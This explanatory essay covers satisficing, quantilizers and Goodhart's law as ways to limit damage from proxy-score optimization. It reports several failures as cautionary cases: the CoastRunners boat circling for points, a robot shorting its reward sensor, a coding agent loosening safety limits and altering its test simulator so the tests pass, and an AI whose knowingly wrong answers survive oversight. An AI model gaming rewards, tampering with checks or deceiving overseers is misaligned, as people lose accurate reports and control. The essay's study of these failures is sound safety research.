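# Choosing Actions That Pass a Check Instead of Maximizing a Score, When Information Is Hidden

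## What does it mean to settle for a verified-good action?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what each choice will lead to. The standard answer is to give every possible outcome a number, weight each number by its probability, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the largest total. An agent that follows this rule is a maximizer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes two bets. One loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances, for an average gain of €5. The other has the same stakes but loses two times in three, so its average gain is zero. A maximizer who cares only about money takes the first bet.

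An agent that settles for a verified-good action looks for one that is good enough and takes it once a check has confirmed that it is. The safety argument for such agents starts from the gap between an action's true value and its proxy score. True value is how good the action is by the standard the designers care about. Often nobody can measure that, so the designers give the agent a proxy score, a number they can measure that usually rises and falls with true value. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected proxy score, even in cases where the score doesn't track true value. The hope is that an agent that settles for "good enough" would end up in those cases less often.

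### Simon's house seller

The idea of settling is older than the safety argument. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that maximizing demands more knowledge and computation than any real person has. In one of his examples, a man selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers at or above that count as 1, lower offers count as 0, and he takes the first offer that counts as 1. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology.

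Simon named this behavior "satisficing" a year later, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the research that followed. The survey reduces it to a short procedure in which a person sets an aspiration level and searches until an option meets it. If none does within a fixed period, the person adjusts the level and keeps searching. Nearly all the used-car dealers in one study worked this way, starting with a high price and cutting it at regular intervals until the car sold.

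Simon argued that a seller who would accept $16,000 may never get to choose between that offer and one for $25,000, because the seller often has to answer one offer before the next arrives. This was his reply to the objection that the seller would still prefer the higher price. Examining options also takes effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and found that a player who looks only for a clearly winning line could manage by examining fewer than a hundred.

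Maximizers can use thresholds too. In an appendix, Simon showed that a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers can calculate the best acceptance price, which on any given day equals what he can expect to get by waiting. That seller is maximizing. A satisficer gets the threshold from somewhere else, such as habit, a rough guess or an instruction, and never considers whether further search would be worthwhile.

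### A bounded goal is not bounded effort

One shortcut, suggested by Simon's two-valued payoff, is to keep the maximizer and give it a utility of 1 if the goal is met and 0 otherwise. The agent then has nothing to gain beyond success, so we might expect it to do the job and stop.

It won't. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron. Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

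E[U | a] = 1 × P(full | a) + 0 × P(not full | a) = P(full | a).

So the broom ranks its actions by the probability of success. Even at 99.9 percent, a broom with spare resources has a reason to fetch more water, because the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The utility can't exceed 1, but the probability can always get closer to 1, so the formula contains no point at which to stop. The same equivalence appears in economics. Artinger and colleagues point out that minimizing the chance of bankruptcy is computationally the same as maximizing Simon's step function.

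GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization* gives the extreme example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. If using a little more energy always makes success slightly more likely, the plan that maximizes the chance of success uses all the energy the AI can get.

An effort penalty, such as subtracting a small amount from the broom's score for every bucket, would give it a stopping point, where the penalty for the next bucket exceeds what the bucket adds. But the penalty is another proxy, and the broom still maximizes the total, so it will look for ways to move water that don't register as buckets. The *Mild optimization* entry raises a similar worry that an agent driving its measured side effects toward zero is likely to exploit any flaw in the measure.

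Mickey wanted a limit on how hard the broom tries. A threshold on the probability of success comes closer to this, such as accepting any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of painting the car. This rule allows the agent to stop early but doesn't require it to, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also meets the threshold. Simon's seller behaves modestly partly because he considers offers one at a time, in the order they come, and stops at the first acceptable one. If a search procedure with the same threshold happens to produce the most extreme plan first, the satisficer will carry out that plan.

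### What a check adds

The house seller can see the amount of each offer, but in most decisions the agent can only estimate how good an option is. A satisficer that trusts its estimate may stop at an option that only looks acceptable, such as a $16,000 offer from a buyer who doesn't have the money.

A seller asks for a letter from the buyer's bank before signing. Whoever reads the letter and approves or refuses the sale is the checker. A checker, which much of the literature calls a "verifier," is the procedure, program or person that accepts or rejects a proposed action. The letter is a certificate, meaning evidence supplied with an action that lets the checker confirm the action meets a stated bound. If the letter is forged and the sale goes through anyway, the sale is an accepted error, an action that passes the check although its true value is low.

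One of Simon's 1955 decision rules is a strict form of this. It is to find a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then look for an action whose every possible outcome falls inside that set. A chess player who sees a forced mate has found such an action, and plays it without looking for another. The player has shown, without using probabilities, that the move is good enough, provided the list of possible replies is complete. That condition is easy to meet in chess and hard to meet almost everywhere else, and Simon was clear that in many situations no action will pass.

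A recent descendant of this method applies the rule to the average outcome instead of every outcome. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the user describes a set of acceptable results instead of a score to maximize. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 apiece. The algorithm finds a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each history of observations, and guarantees that the expected totals fall within the acceptable set whenever that is achievable.

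The guarantee requires an accurate model of the environment and an agent that can see the environment's full state. It also applies only to the average result, so an agent that brings home nothing half the time and twenty apples the other half still meets a target of ten pieces of fruit.

### The boat that lost every race

A check can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

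The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way around the track. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, but *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports that it lost every race.

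This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated task while defeating its purpose. Many machine-learning papers call it reward hacking. DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as having changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. The boat was therefore not malfunctioning, and a better maximizer would only have circled more efficiently.

The usual yardstick for such losses is regret, the value lost compared with the best policy in hindsight. Everitt and colleagues count it in true reward. If G(π) is the total true reward that a policy π can expect, then

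regret(π) = max over π′ of G(π′) − G(π).

Suppose a finished race is worth 1 and a race spent in the lagoon is worth 0. After a hundred races, the circling boat has a regret of 100, the worst possible, even though it beats humans on the scoreboard. Satisficing regret is a less strict measure for an agent with a threshold. It adds up only the shortfalls below the threshold, so it stays at zero as long as every chosen action meets the threshold.

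A threshold on the score would not reliably have stopped the boat from circling in the lagoon. If the passing mark is the average human score, racing at an average human standard passes, but so does circling, which scores 20 percent higher. The agent settles on whichever it tries first. A check that the boat had crossed the finish line would have rejected circling, but the score didn't include one.

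### Who cannot see what

Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could tell what was wrong. The harder cases involve hidden information, meaning facts that affect an action's value but that the agent, the checker or both cannot observe. It matters a good deal which of them lacks the information.

When an agent cannot see the state of the world, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action changes the state, a reward, and a set of observations that give imperfect clues to the state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

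Suppose a pump is equally likely to be sound or cracked. The agent can listen to it, start it, or send it for repair, but it cannot open the casing. A sound pump is silent on four out of five listens, and a cracked pump on one out of five. After one silence, the probability that the pump is sound is 4/5, and after a second it is 16/17, or about 94 percent. If the rule is "start the pump once it is at least 90 percent likely to be sound," two silences are enough. One in seventeen of the pumps that the agent starts will be cracked. These are accepted errors, which occur even though the agent reasons correctly and follows its rule. Requiring a third silence would reduce the share to one in sixty-five, but the agent would have to listen more.

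More listening does not help when no one scoring the action can see its true value. Everitt and colleagues mention a cleaning robot whose designers want a clean house but have no objective measure of cleanliness. They also imagine a robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The pump's noise averages out over many listens, but a thousand readings taken in the shower would all be wrong in the same direction.

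In the third situation, the agent knows something the checker does not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system whose confident answers stand up to scrutiny from human overseers, although the system knows they are incorrect. In the pump example, an operator who has seen the crack would send the inspector only the silent recordings. The inspector's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody selected the recordings, and the operator has every opportunity to select them. Shah and colleagues expect oversight to get harder as the gap between the system's abilities and the overseer's widens.

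### Three ways to settle

Designs called settling differ in what ends the search. Simon's, the simplest, stops at the first option whose score reaches the threshold. It takes little computation and needs no outside checker, but the option it picks depends on the order in which the search produces them.

A quantilizer removes that dependence on search order by choosing at random. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a formal version of satisficing. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a human might do in the same position, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Human players rarely spend a boat race circling in a lagoon. A quantilizer trained on their play could still do so, but it would not circle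 every time just because circling scores highest.

The most demanding design acts only when it has a proof or certificate, and otherwise does nothing or falls back on a default known to be safe. The strictest agents require a formal proof before each action, which matters most for programs that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent will pass up many good actions because it cannot prove they are good. It is also only as safe as the statement it proves. The circling boat could easily have certified that its score would exceed the human average, but not that it would finish the race.

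## Why does taking the highest-scoring action go wrong when true value is hidden?

An action's proxy score equals its true value plus some error. Even if the error averages zero across all actions, it will be positive on average for the highest-scoring action, because picking the highest score selects for error as well as for value. The more actions a maximizer searches through, the larger that error is likely to be.

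Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Taller players tend to be better, so the coach does better than by picking at random. But the team's skill will stand out less than its height, which will disappoint a coach who expected the two to match. This disappointment is called the optimizer's curse. It is also the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which began as a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How bad the measure becomes depends mostly on the distribution of its errors.

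### Normal errors do little harm

Suppose that true value and error are independent and that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A result from Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, then gives the share of a very high score that is true value, counting from the average:

share = variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error).

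If true value has variance 4 and error has variance 1, true value accounts for four fifths of how far a score is expected to be above average. The best-scoring of a thousand such actions scores about 7.2 above average, of which about 5.8 is true value and 1.4 is error. Someone who could see true value directly would get about 6.5 by choosing the best action. So the maximizer overestimates its choice but still chooses well, and it would do better with a million actions. The correlation between score and true value among the top scorers shrinks toward zero, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it shrinks extremely slowly.

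A maximizer that knows how its errors behave can also correct for them. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, true values follow a bell curve with variance 1, and every score is off by exactly 10, equally likely to be too high or too low. An action that scores 11 is then almost certainly worth 1, and one that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so an agent that corrects for the error takes the action that scored −8. This works only if the agent's prior (the probabilities it starts from) allows for the errors that actually occur. They doubt that a prior can anticipate the flaws in a proposal that a search picked because it looked good according to that same prior.

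### With heavy tails, the gain can vanish

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In symbols, e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

As a crude example, suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and scores are accurate except that one action in 10,000 has a glitch. The glitch adds a random amount of up to a million to the score, unrelated to true value. If a maximizer has 100 actions to choose from, probably none has a glitch, and on average it gets a true value of about 9.85. If it has a million actions, about a hundred have glitches, and it chooses the one with the largest glitch. Its choice is then worth 5 on average, the same as an action picked at random.

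*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version. It considers all actions whose score exceeds a threshold and lets the threshold rise. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of those actions falls back to the average over all actions, because extremely high scores almost always come from large errors. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit.

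Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold could also model a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions, so a satisficer can fail in the same way. In the example with glitches, a satisficer that accepts any score above 9 gets an average true value of about 9.5, because only about one in a thousand acceptable actions has a glitch. If its threshold is 11, every acceptable action has a glitch and the average falls back to 5.

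The decline can happen even when the score correlates almost perfectly with true value. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze, true value lies between 0 and 1, the error follows a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), and the correlation between score and true value is about 0.99999. As selection gets stricter, expected true value first rises, then drops sharply to what it would be with no selection. From cases like this, they derive a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of the candidates would be unwise, and safely keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

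### Errors that favor bad actions

If errors are independent of true value, searching for a high score may gain nothing, but it can't make the expected result worse than average. A better action needs a smaller error to pass a given score threshold, so it passes at least as often as a worse one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also treats a return to the average as the worst case under independence.

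The boat in the lagoon did far worse than average because its score was most wrong where its true value was lowest. When errors depend on true value like this, there is no limit to how bad the result can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, yet the expected true value of the top scorers falls toward minus infinity. This happens only because worse actions have heavier-tailed errors, so the most extreme scores come from the worst actions.

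Thinner tails don't necessarily help, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which low true values tend to come with large errors. True value sinks to its minimum as the score rises, and it sinks faster when the error's tail is thinner. Even normal errors can do damage if they run against true value. With a covariance c between the two, the share of a high score that is true value becomes

(variance of true value + c) / (variance of true value + variance of error + 2c).

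If true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and c is −1.5, the share is −0.25, and the top scorer is worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that true value varies more than the error does.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate what they call a toy model of a recommender system, a program that chooses what to show a user. The user's tastes drift toward whatever the system has already shown. The proxy underestimates this drift, and that one wrong number is its only error. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, about 61,000, has a true score of 986, while the best version has a true score of about 56,500.

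Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that designers can't find out in advance what kind of errors their score has, because measuring the error would require a formula for the true goal, and nobody has one. On this view, no one can know beforehand at what point more optimization will start to hurt. This goes slightly too far, because the distribution of scores gives some evidence about the errors. Kwa and colleagues examined a small and a medium-sized reward model (programs trained to score a language model's answers) and found mostly light-tailed scores. But ordinary sampling rarely reaches the extreme scores that a strong maximizer would find, and a light tail does not show that the errors are independent of true value.

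### The corrupt-reward problem

Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption that errors are random. In their model, a corrupt-reward decision process, an agent moves between states, and each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent never sees R(s). It sees an observed reward, which a corruption function C produces from the true one:

observed reward in s = C(s, R(s)).

In most states, C doesn't change the reward. For the robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, C turns every true reward in the shower into 1. In the boat race, C raises the reward on the loop through the lagoon. The agent doesn't know R or C, only a class of environments that might include its own. Its score is its worst-case regret, which is its highest regret across the environments in that class.

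Everitt and colleagues prove that if the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, an agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem and prove it by pairing each environment with its mirror image.

Take any environment, with true reward R and corruption C. In its mirror image, good and bad trade places, so the true reward is R′(s) = 1 − R(s). The corruption function flips the reward back before doing what C did, so C′(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror image is therefore

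C′(s, R′(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)),

which is exactly what the agent sees in the original.

Since the agent sees the same things in both environments, it behaves the same way in both. At every step, the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. If a policy's expected total true reward over t steps is G in the original environment, it is t − G in the mirror image.

Now let M be the highest total that any policy can expect in the original, and m the lowest. The largest possible regret there is M − m. In the mirror image, the policy that was worst becomes the best, with a total of t − m. So our policy's two regrets are

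- M − G in the original, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image.

They add up to M − m whatever G is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Taking the environment with the largest M − m as the original completes the proof.

Suppose the robot can spend each of 100 steps either in the shower or baking cakes. In one world only cakes have value, in the other only showers do, and its sensor gives the same readings in both. If it spends every step on one activity, it loses 100 in the world where only the other has value. Splitting the steps equally loses 50 in either world, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

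No policy can beat the theorem's bound without an assumption that ties observed reward to true reward. This includes satisficers and agents that wait for a certificate based on the observed reward. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, observed reward gives no information about true reward. A designer who has tested the sensor in the kitchen already knows more than the theorem assumes. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for pessimism about real systems, but it does mean that anyone offering a safety guarantee has to state the assumption it depends on.

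### Aiming at true reward is not enough

Everitt and colleagues also test whether it helps to assume that corruption is rare and build an agent that cares about true reward. Their other assumptions favor the agent too. At most a fixed number of states are corrupt, and the agent can never get trapped and can stay in any state. At least half of the risky states, the ones where corruption is possible, have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

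They compare two agents that start with a prior over environments and update it as they observe. One maximizes expected observed reward. The other maximizes expected true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence, so it would avoid the shower if it suspected the sensor there. Both can end up with an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, out of a maximum of 1, where n is the number of risky states.

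For example, suppose there are ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two rooms are corrupt. After visiting all ten, the agent that aims at true reward must decide where to stay. It might distrust the reading of 1 and choose the room that reads 0.9. But that room could really be worth 0.1, while the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1 and the other eight readings are accurate. The agent would see the same readings in this world, so it would make the same choice. It would earn 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1, for a regret of 0.9. For any other room it might choose, there is a similar world in which that choice does badly.

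More experience doesn't help here, because the agent can observe a room's reward only from inside it, and the reading never changes. Readings from other rooms could expose the false ones. Committing to a single room also makes things worse, since only two of the ten are corrupt, which is why Everitt and colleagues turn to random choice.

The result requires a prior that makes the agent strictly prefer one state after it has seen them all, and nearly every prior meets this condition. A more serious limitation is that the regret is worst-case. The agent may have given the unlucky world a probability of one in a million, and if that figure is accurate, its choice was sensible. The theorem is a warning for designers who can't be sure the agent's prior is accurate, which probably includes most designers of capable agents, as Demski and Garrabrant's doubts about priors suggest.

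### How much must a safe objective specify?

Everitt and colleagues ask what an agent can learn from a faulty reward, while Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much the designer would have to tell the agent. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and it is "consequentialist," meaning that it rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

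They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot with a random, untrained controller knows nothing about the world or what anyone wants, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random objective is much more dangerous, because it will competently rearrange the world into something no one asked for. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v, set between the performance of these two robots.

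In Kwa and colleagues' model, independent heavy-tailed errors can at worst return the agent to the average action. The average action is probably harmless if the actions come from ordinary human behavior, but Marklund and colleagues would expect it to be catastrophic if the actions include everything a superintelligent agent could bring about.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on I, the number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must carry if the agent is to reach the threshold:

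I ≥ (1/p) × D, where D = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

Here b is a level slightly above what the agent would achieve with a random objective. D roughly tracks the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the possible environments. The highest attainability of any outcome is p. If p is small, most safe outcomes will turn out to be unavailable, so the designer has to list many alternatives.

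Suppose v = 0.5 and b = 0.001, so D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If p is one in a billion, it must contain at least half a gigabyte. Neither amount is prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D counts the bits needed to single out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. Halving b also adds only about half a bit to D when v is 0.5. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or almost never attainable.

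The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent between clusters. The same bound holds if p is redefined as the highest attainability of any cluster. They argue that p would stay tiny, assuming that similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments.

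The bound depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose one of the clusters is "the agent switches itself off and the power grid runs as before." A capable agent could bring this about in nearly every environment, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. This suggests that the case for enormous objectives is weakest when the agent has a reliable and harmless default. It doesn't prove that a short objective would be safe, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

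The argument also assumes that what is possible in an environment tells the agent nothing about what the designer wants, and that the designer cannot correct the objective later. In the paper's example, a coding agent for an energy company has to reduce outages and keep the code passing its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The paper acknowledges that a designer who noticed could patch the objective, but warns that there are too many possible failures to rule out beforehand. It recommends research on objectives that keep updating as the agent asks questions and receives feedback. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that learns its objective from people may have a reason to change what they want into something easier to satisfy.

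### Some optimization can help

The bound applies to an agent that maximizes its proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing, and shifts only somewhat toward those with higher proxy reward. The agent ignores the proxy when a parameter λ is zero, and approaches a maximizer as λ grows. They prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law", which is that if some of the starting policies are truly better than others, some proxy and some λ above zero do better than the starting policies, however few bits the designer may use.

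The proof uses a proxy that is a small multiple of true reward, k × R, plus independent normal noise. When λ is zero, the rate at which true value rises with λ is

k × (expected variance of true value among the starting policies).

This is positive, so a small enough step must raise true value. But the proof doesn't show how large the step can be before true value starts to fall, and it doesn't cover proxies like the boat's score, whose errors favor bad actions. The gain may also be very small, because a proxy that carries few bits needs a small k, and true value rises more slowly when k is smaller.

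## Does choosing at random among good-enough actions limit the damage?

A maximizer takes a harmful action whenever that action has the highest score, even if such actions are rare. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution, so it will usually not pick a rare harmful action. Its guarantee comes from a limit on how much more likely any action can become than it was under that distribution.

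### The 1/q guarantee

Let D be the trusted distribution, and let D(a) be the probability it gives to action a. A q-quantilizer collects the highest-scoring actions until their total probability under D reaches q, then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D. Those probabilities add up to q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1:

Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions in the top fraction, and Q(a) = 0 for the rest.

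An action that straddles the cutoff gets a smaller share. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates D. As q approaches 0, it turns into a maximizer that can choose only among actions D might produce.

In every case, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, measured by any standard that never goes below zero. Then

expected harm under Q = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ D(a) h(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm under D.

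So a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times the expected harm of D, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful, because the agent's rule doesn't use h. MIRI gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer, which might lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. If humans would do this one time in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most one time in ten million.

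### One trick among 10,000 actions

Suppose D gives equal probability to 10,000 actions. A hundred of them are good, with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 10. One is a trick, with a score of 100 and a true value of −300. The rest score 0 and are worth 0. A maximizer takes the trick and gets −300. An agent that picks at random among actions scoring above 9 has 101 to choose from, so it can expect

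(100 × 10 − 300)/101 ≈ 6.9.

This agent is a quantilizer with a q of 0.0101. D's expected harm is 300/10,000, or 0.03, and the quantilizer's is 300/101, or about 2.97. That is exactly 1/q times as much, the most the guarantee allows, but the agent still does well overall.

With 20 tricks instead of one, 120 actions pass and the expected value is

(100 × 10 − 20 × 300)/120 ≈ −42.

The guarantee still holds, but D's expected harm is now 0.6, and multiplying it by 1/q gives 50, far more than the good actions contribute. Four tricks would be enough to make the agent lose on average. The twenty tricks here are one in six of the actions that pass, and the average outcome depends on that share rather than on their share of all 10,000 actions. Demski and Garrabrant compare the choice to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas a hard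 optimizer might select from only bad apples.

Shrinking q can raise the agent's average score while lowering its true value. With one trick among the actions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 31 instead of the top 101 raises its average score from 10.9 to 12.9, but its true value drops from 6.9 to 0. If it picks from the top ten, its average score is 19 and its true value is −21. Demski and Garrabrant describe the acceptable level of risk as a knob that seems to improve performance when turned, until the agent fails, possibly all at once.

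A plain satisficer with a threshold of 9 accepts the same 101 actions, but it takes the first one its search finds, which could be the trick every time. If it instead draws candidates at random from D until one passes, it is a quantilizer and can expect 6.9. The guarantee therefore comes from the random sampling. A fixed threshold also doesn't control q. If the threshold rises from 9 to 11, only the trick passes, so q falls to 1/10,000 and the harm multiplier rises to 10,000.

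A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top tenth, which would skip the very top scores, where the trick is. In the example with one trick, leaving out the highest-scoring action would raise the expected value to 10. Another commenter doubts that this would help much in practice, because the lower band probably contains bad actions too. Skipping the top scores wouldn't help at all if the trick scored 10, like the good actions.

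### In what sense is this optimal?

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a narrow sense. Suppose a designer requires the agent's expected harm to be at most 1/q times D's, whatever the harm turns out to be. If a single action a does all the harm, the agent meets this requirement only if it takes a with probability at most D(a)/q. Any action might be the harmful one, so this limit applies to every action. The agent gets the highest expected proxy score within these limits by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

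So the quantilizer is the best choice for a designer who trusts D and knows nothing else about which actions cause harm. With more knowledge, the designer can do better, for instance by removing known tricks from the list of actions.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns Taylor's result into a guarantee about true value and works out when it fails. Carey splits true value into the proxy score and an "implicit reward," which is everything the score leaves out. Suppose the implicit reward is never positive, so that the score can overestimate an action but not underestimate it, and suppose it averages at least −k under D. Then

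expected true value ≥ expected proxy score − k/q.

In the example with one trick, the implicit reward is −400 for the trick and 0 for everything else, so k is 0.04. The guarantee is 10.9 − 0.04/0.0101, or about 6.9, which is what the agent gets.

If an action's score can be too low by any amount but too high only up to a fixed limit, either maximizing or plain imitation has a better guarantee than anything in between. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

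In ordinary behavior, hidden benefits can offset hidden harms. Suppose half of the things people do cause 1,000 units of harm that the score misses, and the other half cause 1,000 units of good. Someone who acts as people usually do causes no net harm on average. But if the harmful half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer does harm every time, because it picks at random from the top-scoring half. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. It is hard to say how often that is true of human actions, but it seems more likely for actions with large and long-lasting consequences.

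Carey also warns about other ways of mixing imitation with optimization. A strategy that gives any probability to an action the demonstrators would never take has no limit on how much it can lose. When the possible actions form a continuum, such strategies include every method that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to the demonstrations.

### Random choice among corrupt rewards

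Everitt and colleagues apply quantilizing to their corrupt-reward model, in which some states show the agent a false reward. Their agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a random state whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays. Everitt and colleagues keep the favorable assumptions under which their other two agents failed. One of these is that high rewards are common, meaning that for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more.

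Let s be the largest share of states that can be corrupt. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most s/(1 − δ). In the worst case a corrupt state is worth 0 and every other state that passes is worth only δ, so the expected true reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − s/(1 − δ)).

A low δ lets in mediocre states. A high δ leaves so few states that corrupt ones can make up much of what remains. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √s, which gives

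average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √s)².

If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06, while the other two agents can have a regret close to 1. The bound rises quickly as the share of corrupt states grows. In the earlier example with ten rooms, two of them possibly corrupt, the bound is 0.69, compared with 0.9 for an agent that settles on the room it thinks best.

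Random choice helps because the false rewards tend to be in exactly the states the agent prefers. It would gain nothing if they were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. A program that shuffles each list before sorting is safe from anyone who supplies the slow ones on purpose.

The outcome also depends on what the agent randomizes over. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a true reward of almost 1, while 99 others lead to a corrupt state where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. An agent that chooses randomly among actions ends up in the corrupt state about 99 times in 100. The quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states, so it reaches the honest one half the time. Choosing among policies can fail in the same way as choosing among actions, because thousands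 of policies may all collect their reward from one corrupt state. The paper's general version therefore samples from policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. Everitt and colleagues offer this version for theoretical purposes only, since the agent would first have to evaluate every fixed policy.

They tested the simpler idea on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 each, and empty squares were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with two others. The first used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action and mostly takes the best. The second used a "softmax" version of Q-learning, which chooses at random but favors actions with higher learned values. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

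| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantilising agent did much better in most cases, and its observed reward was similar. With one goal square, both that square and the corrupt square pass all three thresholds, so an even draw between them should give about 0.45 at each threshold. The measured averages are lower and fall steeply as δ rises, which the definition of the agent doesn't explain. With two and four goal squares, the results are mostly close to the 0.6 and 0.72 that an even draw would give.

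Results also vary widely around the averages. The agent stays on whichever square it draws, so a run tends to go either well or very badly. That may be acceptable for a fleet of cheap robots, but less so for a system that runs only once.

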